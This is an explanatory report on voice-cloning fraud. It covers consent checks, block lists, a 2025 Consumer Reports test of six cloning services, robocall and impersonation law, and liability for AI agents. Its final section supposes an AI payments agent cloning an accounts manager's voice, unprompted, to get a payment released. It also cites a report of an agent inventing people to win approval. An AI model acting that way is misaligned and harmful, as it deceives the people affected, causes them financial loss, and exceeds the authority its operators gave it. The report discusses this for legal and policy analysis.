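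## What do developers and the law do about voice impersonation?

A signed order protects a company that has set up the software for it, but doesn't help a grandmother who gets a call from a cloned voice. Developers can try to stop impostors from making clones, and lawmakers can punish people who make, spread or use them. The developers' measures work only on services that adopt them. Most of the laws are better suited to published recordings and mass calls than to a single private call from someone nobody can identify.

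### Asking the speaker

OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a system that clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but did not release it to the public. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a preview for a few partners. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users make clones. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used it. It thought a widely released service should also verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices.

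By October 2026, OpenAI was offering voice cloning to selected customers and had built such a check. The speaker records a set sentence giving consent, and OpenAI rejects the request if that recording and the sample to be cloned come from different people. This is a new use of speaker verification. Because the software only compares the two recordings, the check can protect anyone, famous or not.

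The check could also exclude some of the people who most need a clone. Doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. A patient like her might be unable to read out a consent sentence. A developer can make exceptions, but its staff have to judge each case.

ElevenLabs' *Safety* page describes a technological check only for "Professional Voice Cloning", the company's higher-quality tool. According to an older version of the page, this check, called voiceCAPTCHA, lets people clone only their own voice. But an impostor may not need the better tool, because a rougher clone could be good enough for a short call.

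### Consumer Reports' test

In March 2025, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice cloning companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reports that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed.

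Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got around this. Descript required a specific spoken statement of consent, the only safeguard of the six that was even somewhat effective. The statement is hard to fake unless another service will clone the voice, so a company that requires one still depends on its competitors to prevent unauthorized cloning.

Most of the companies also knew little about their customers. According to Claburn, anyone could open an account with Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT or Descript by giving a name and an email address, so Descript had one of the weakest identity checks even though it had the best consent check.

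Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small, relied partly on companies' accounts of themselves, and did not get answers from every company. These limits matter little for the main finding, because the testers made clones without the speaker's permission. But the test does not show how often criminals use these services.

### Blocked voices

A service can also refuse to clone particular people's voices. ElevenLabs blocks hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me, voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. But a report described by Huo (2024) in *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* found that some of the most popular tools still let users impersonate political leaders.

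Developers would have trouble extending a block list to everyone. Suppose the software compares each new voice with *n* blocked voices, and wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it refuses an honest user is:

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a voice-cloning service checked each submitted voice against 500 blocked voices, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match in each comparison, it would wrongly refuse about 0.5% of users. With a million blocked voices, it would refuse more than 99.99%. The error rate is invented, and real errors are not independent, but wrongful refusals would still increase as the list grows. Blocking can therefore protect a small number of prominent people, such as presidents, but not every accounts manager, who has to rely on the consent check.

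### Tracing a clone to its maker

Tracing worked after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The security company Pindrop concluded that the audio came from ElevenLabs' technology, and ElevenLabs then suspended the user responsible, according to an unnamed source cited in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). This happened within a week, but thousands of people had already received the call. Tracing leads only to an account, which may be in a false name if the service never checked the user's identity.

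ElevenLabs offers the public a classifier that recognises audio made with its tools, and supports C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. Both can help someone who has a recording, but they are of little use during a live call, because an ordinary telephone line carries the sound without the record of origin.

### What has changed since the test

OpenAI's consent check is clearly better than having users tick a box. Other developers appear to have changed less. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED (U.S. Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after the user had the clone. These figures would be better evidence of how well the safeguards work than a list of them.

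ElevenLabs responded that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including automated and human reviews, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The other three companies did not immediately reply to Axios.

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company still relied on users ticking a box and that its script-reading check gave no real protection. The testers say they cloned Biden's voice and made it repeat the New Hampshire message. These are a campaigning organisation's allegations, not a regulator's findings. If they are accurate, one of the companies that did badly in 2025 had not fixed the central problem 16 months later.

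### Models that anyone can download

Consent checks, block lists and account bans run on the developer's computers. When a developer releases a model openly, people can download it and run it on their own computers, without these measures unless they choose to add them. The developer cannot suspend users it does not know about or recall copies people already have. F5-TTS and Qwen3-TTS, two of the cloning systems compared earlier, are both openly released.

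There are good reasons to release voice-cloning models openly. Someone losing their speech can keep a clone of their voice on their own device, without sending recordings to a company or losing the voice if the company closes. Researchers can adapt an open model to a language that no business finds profitable to support. They can also use open models to generate examples for training fake-speech detectors. When similar models are already public, holding back one more may prevent little fraud.

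That last argument weakens when a new model is much better or easier to use than the existing ones. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, told Claburn that open-source software complicates matters but pressing companies to do better is still worthwhile. Safeguards on commercial services can stop a casual impostor who won't install software. They are less likely to stop an organised group, especially since the security researchers quoted in Hassan's letters found live cloning within reach of people with "even limited technical and financial means".

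### Robocalls

Telephone fraud was a crime before voice cloning existed. Hassan's letters mention a New York man who received a prison sentence in 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives, but prosecutors can prove fraud without proving that a voice was cloned. New rules matter more for conduct that is hard to prosecute as fraud, and for the companies whose services impostors use.

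The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts American calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the FCC (2024) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The agency announced in a press release that this made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but JD Supra points out that the ruling is not a total ban. A business may use an AI voice if the person it calls has agreed beforehand or an exemption applies, but an impostor will not have that agreement.

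The ruling also covers some calls in which a person controls the artificial voice, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains. It is less clear how the ruling applies to live voice conversion, in which a person speaks every word and software changes the sound. The Act's voice restrictions mainly protect mobile and residential lines, so a call to an accounts manager's desk phone in a director's cloned voice may fall outside them.

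The FCC, state attorneys general and the people who receive the calls can take action against the caller. A recipient can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Claims over thousands of robocalls can total millions of dollars, but a family who received one call would get little even if they found the caller.

Courts may not follow the FCC's interpretation, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not accept the agency's reading of the Act. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* describes two later decisions that rejected the FCC's long-standing guidance on written consent. Courts are probably less likely to reject its ruling on AI voices, because "artificial" naturally describes a cloned voice.

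In September 2024, the FCC (2024) proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them. The privacy group EPIC supported telling people during the call that they are hearing AI, and wanted callers to get explicit consent before using a clone of a specific person's voice.

### Posing as a company or a relative

The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, forbids anyone in commerce to pose as a government body or business, or as one of its officers or employees. The rule does not mention voice cloning, but it covers false identities however the impostor creates them. The FTC can go to court to seek civil penalties and refunds for victims.

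The FTC's impersonation rule covers a caller who poses as a company's finance director but not one who poses as somebody's grandson. In 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to individuals and making companies liable for supplying tools they knew, or had reason to know, an impostor would use. The agency had not finished the proposal when Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures after the Rubio impersonation. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* asks the agency to "recommence work" on it.

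The general ban on unfair and deceptive practices still applies, and the complaint against Speechify relies on it. Speechify could respond that the clones are covered by Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The Consumer Federation of America argues that they are not, because Speechify's software creates the speech instead of just hosting it. That reading is plausible, but the complaint does not settle the question.

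### A right to one's own voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice, including a simulation that people can readily identify as theirs. It forbids making someone's voice available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorised. Both the person imitated and a record company that has an exclusive contract with them can sue. The Act also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations.

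Public Citizen, a campaign group, describes the Act as protecting people against strangers who clone their voice and profit from it. That description fits a fake song, but a scammer who phones one family has probably not made the voice available to the public. The clause on tools could matter more for fraud, and the complaint against Speechify invokes the Act. The phrase "primary purpose" is a difficulty because a company can point to narration, dubbing and other honest uses of the same software.

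The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right throughout the United States. The version introduced in April 2025 would let people, their heirs and some licence holders sue over unauthorised digital replicas. Online services would have to remove a replica after a valid notice, and the bill would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas.

In July 2025, Denmark's government published a draft change to copyright law that would let people object when anyone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. People could demand removal and claim compensation under ordinary Danish rules. Like the American measures, the proposal targets publication, not private calls.

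### The free-speech objection

A right to control imitations of one's voice also lets people block others' speech. A comedian might want an imitation of a politician's voice to read out that politician's broken promises, and a filmmaker might recreate a dead person's voice to read their letters. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that NO FAKES would encourage online services to remove lawful parody because they could owe damages for keeping it up.

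One American court has rejected a deepfake law on free speech grounds. Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, then challenged a California law against deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked most of the law in 2024 and ruled the next year that it violated the First Amendment.

Supporters of voice rights reply that their proposals make exceptions for parody, news and commentary, and that the law protected some voices before AI. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), an appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The First Amendment also does not protect fraud.

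The reply is convincing for a call that tricks an accounts office into sending money. It is weaker for removal notices, because an online service has to decide quickly whether a clip is parody and risks more by keeping it than by deleting it. A law that covered only deception for gain would avoid most of this dispute, but it would give less protection to performers whose voices are imitated, as Bette Midler's was.

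### Telling people that a voice is artificial

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure rather than consent, and most of its duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to talk with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate speech must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A business that uses such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evidently creative or satirical work.

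The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. It postponed only part of Article 50, giving providers whose generators were already on the market a few more months to add the machine-readable marks.

National authorities enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher). Article 50 also applies to openly released systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts. A developer that gives its model away must therefore still build in the marking, although it cannot stop a criminal from removing it.

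### Callers abroad

The table compares who each measure binds and how far it reaches.

| Measure | Who it binds | What it forbids or requires | Who enforces it | An anonymous caller abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling | People who make artificial-voice calls | No such calls without consent or an exemption | FCC, states, recipients | Covered if the recipient is in the US |
| FTC rule | Anyone acting in commerce | No posing as a business or government | FTC | Covered if the harm is in the US |
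| ELVIS Act | Publishers of clones and some toolmakers | No unauthorised public use of a voice | Person imitated, some record companies | Hard to sue, and a private call may not count |
| NO FAKES bill | Publishers, online services and some toolmakers | No unauthorised public replicas | Person imitated, heirs, licence holders | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |
| Danish proposal | People who publish imitations | No realistic imitations without consent | Person imitated | Little effect on a private call |
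| Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Disclosure and marking | National authorities | Covered if the output is used in the EU |

A law is of little use if nobody can find the caller or the caller's country will not help. Regulators have therefore turned to the telephone companies that let such calls onto the network. A joint American operation against illegal robocalls in 2023 targeted internet telephone providers, partly because many of the calls come from overseas, according to NAAG's *State Attorney General, Federal Agency and Other Consumer Protection News* (2023).

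The FCC has since proposed that the company where a call originates should verify its customers and monitor their calls. Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026) reports that fifty state attorneys general supported the proposal in July 2026. It could make it harder for a foreign impostor to get an American line, though it would not bring one to court. Like the identity checks that Consumer Reports wants from cloning companies, it would make businesses that regulators can locate responsible for knowing their customers.

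### When an AI agent does it unprompted

If a company's AI payments agent imitates the accounts manager to get a payment released, without being told to, the agent cannot be sued or fined because software is not a legal person. The parties likely to be held liable are the company that used the agent and the developer that built the model.

A company cannot easily avoid liability by blaming its software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay, though the case did not involve impersonation. Since January 2026, a California statute has gone further by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm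 autonomously.

Even with that defence ruled out, a claimant must still prove the rest of the claim. Fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false and meant another person to rely on it, but in the example, no human at the company knew about the call. The ELVIS Act's ban on making a voice public also requires knowledge, so the accounts manager might be unable to use it even if the agent published the clone.

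Negligence may be a better route, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Giving an agent unrestricted use of a telephone and a cloning tool looks more careless now that the UK AI Security Institute has reported an agent inventing people to win approval. However, courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a lost payment. The FTC can bring a deception case without proving intent, but it is not obliged to bring one.

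Scholars disagree about how to fill the gap. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Another approach would treat the agent like an employee. Employers often have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when they disobey instructions. Under that rule, the company would be liable for the false call because the agent made it while doing the company's business.

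The comparison with employees is not settled law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary that courts often consult, treats a computer program as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. Strict responsibility would encourage companies to restrict their AI agents and check the logs. But it could make a small business pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect, which is a reason to make the developer share the cost.

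Contracts can divide that cost between the company and the developer. Hassan asked ElevenLabs whether its agreements do this when someone misuses its product. A contract does not normally bind a victim who never signed it, so a supplier that lost money because of the false call could still sue either business.
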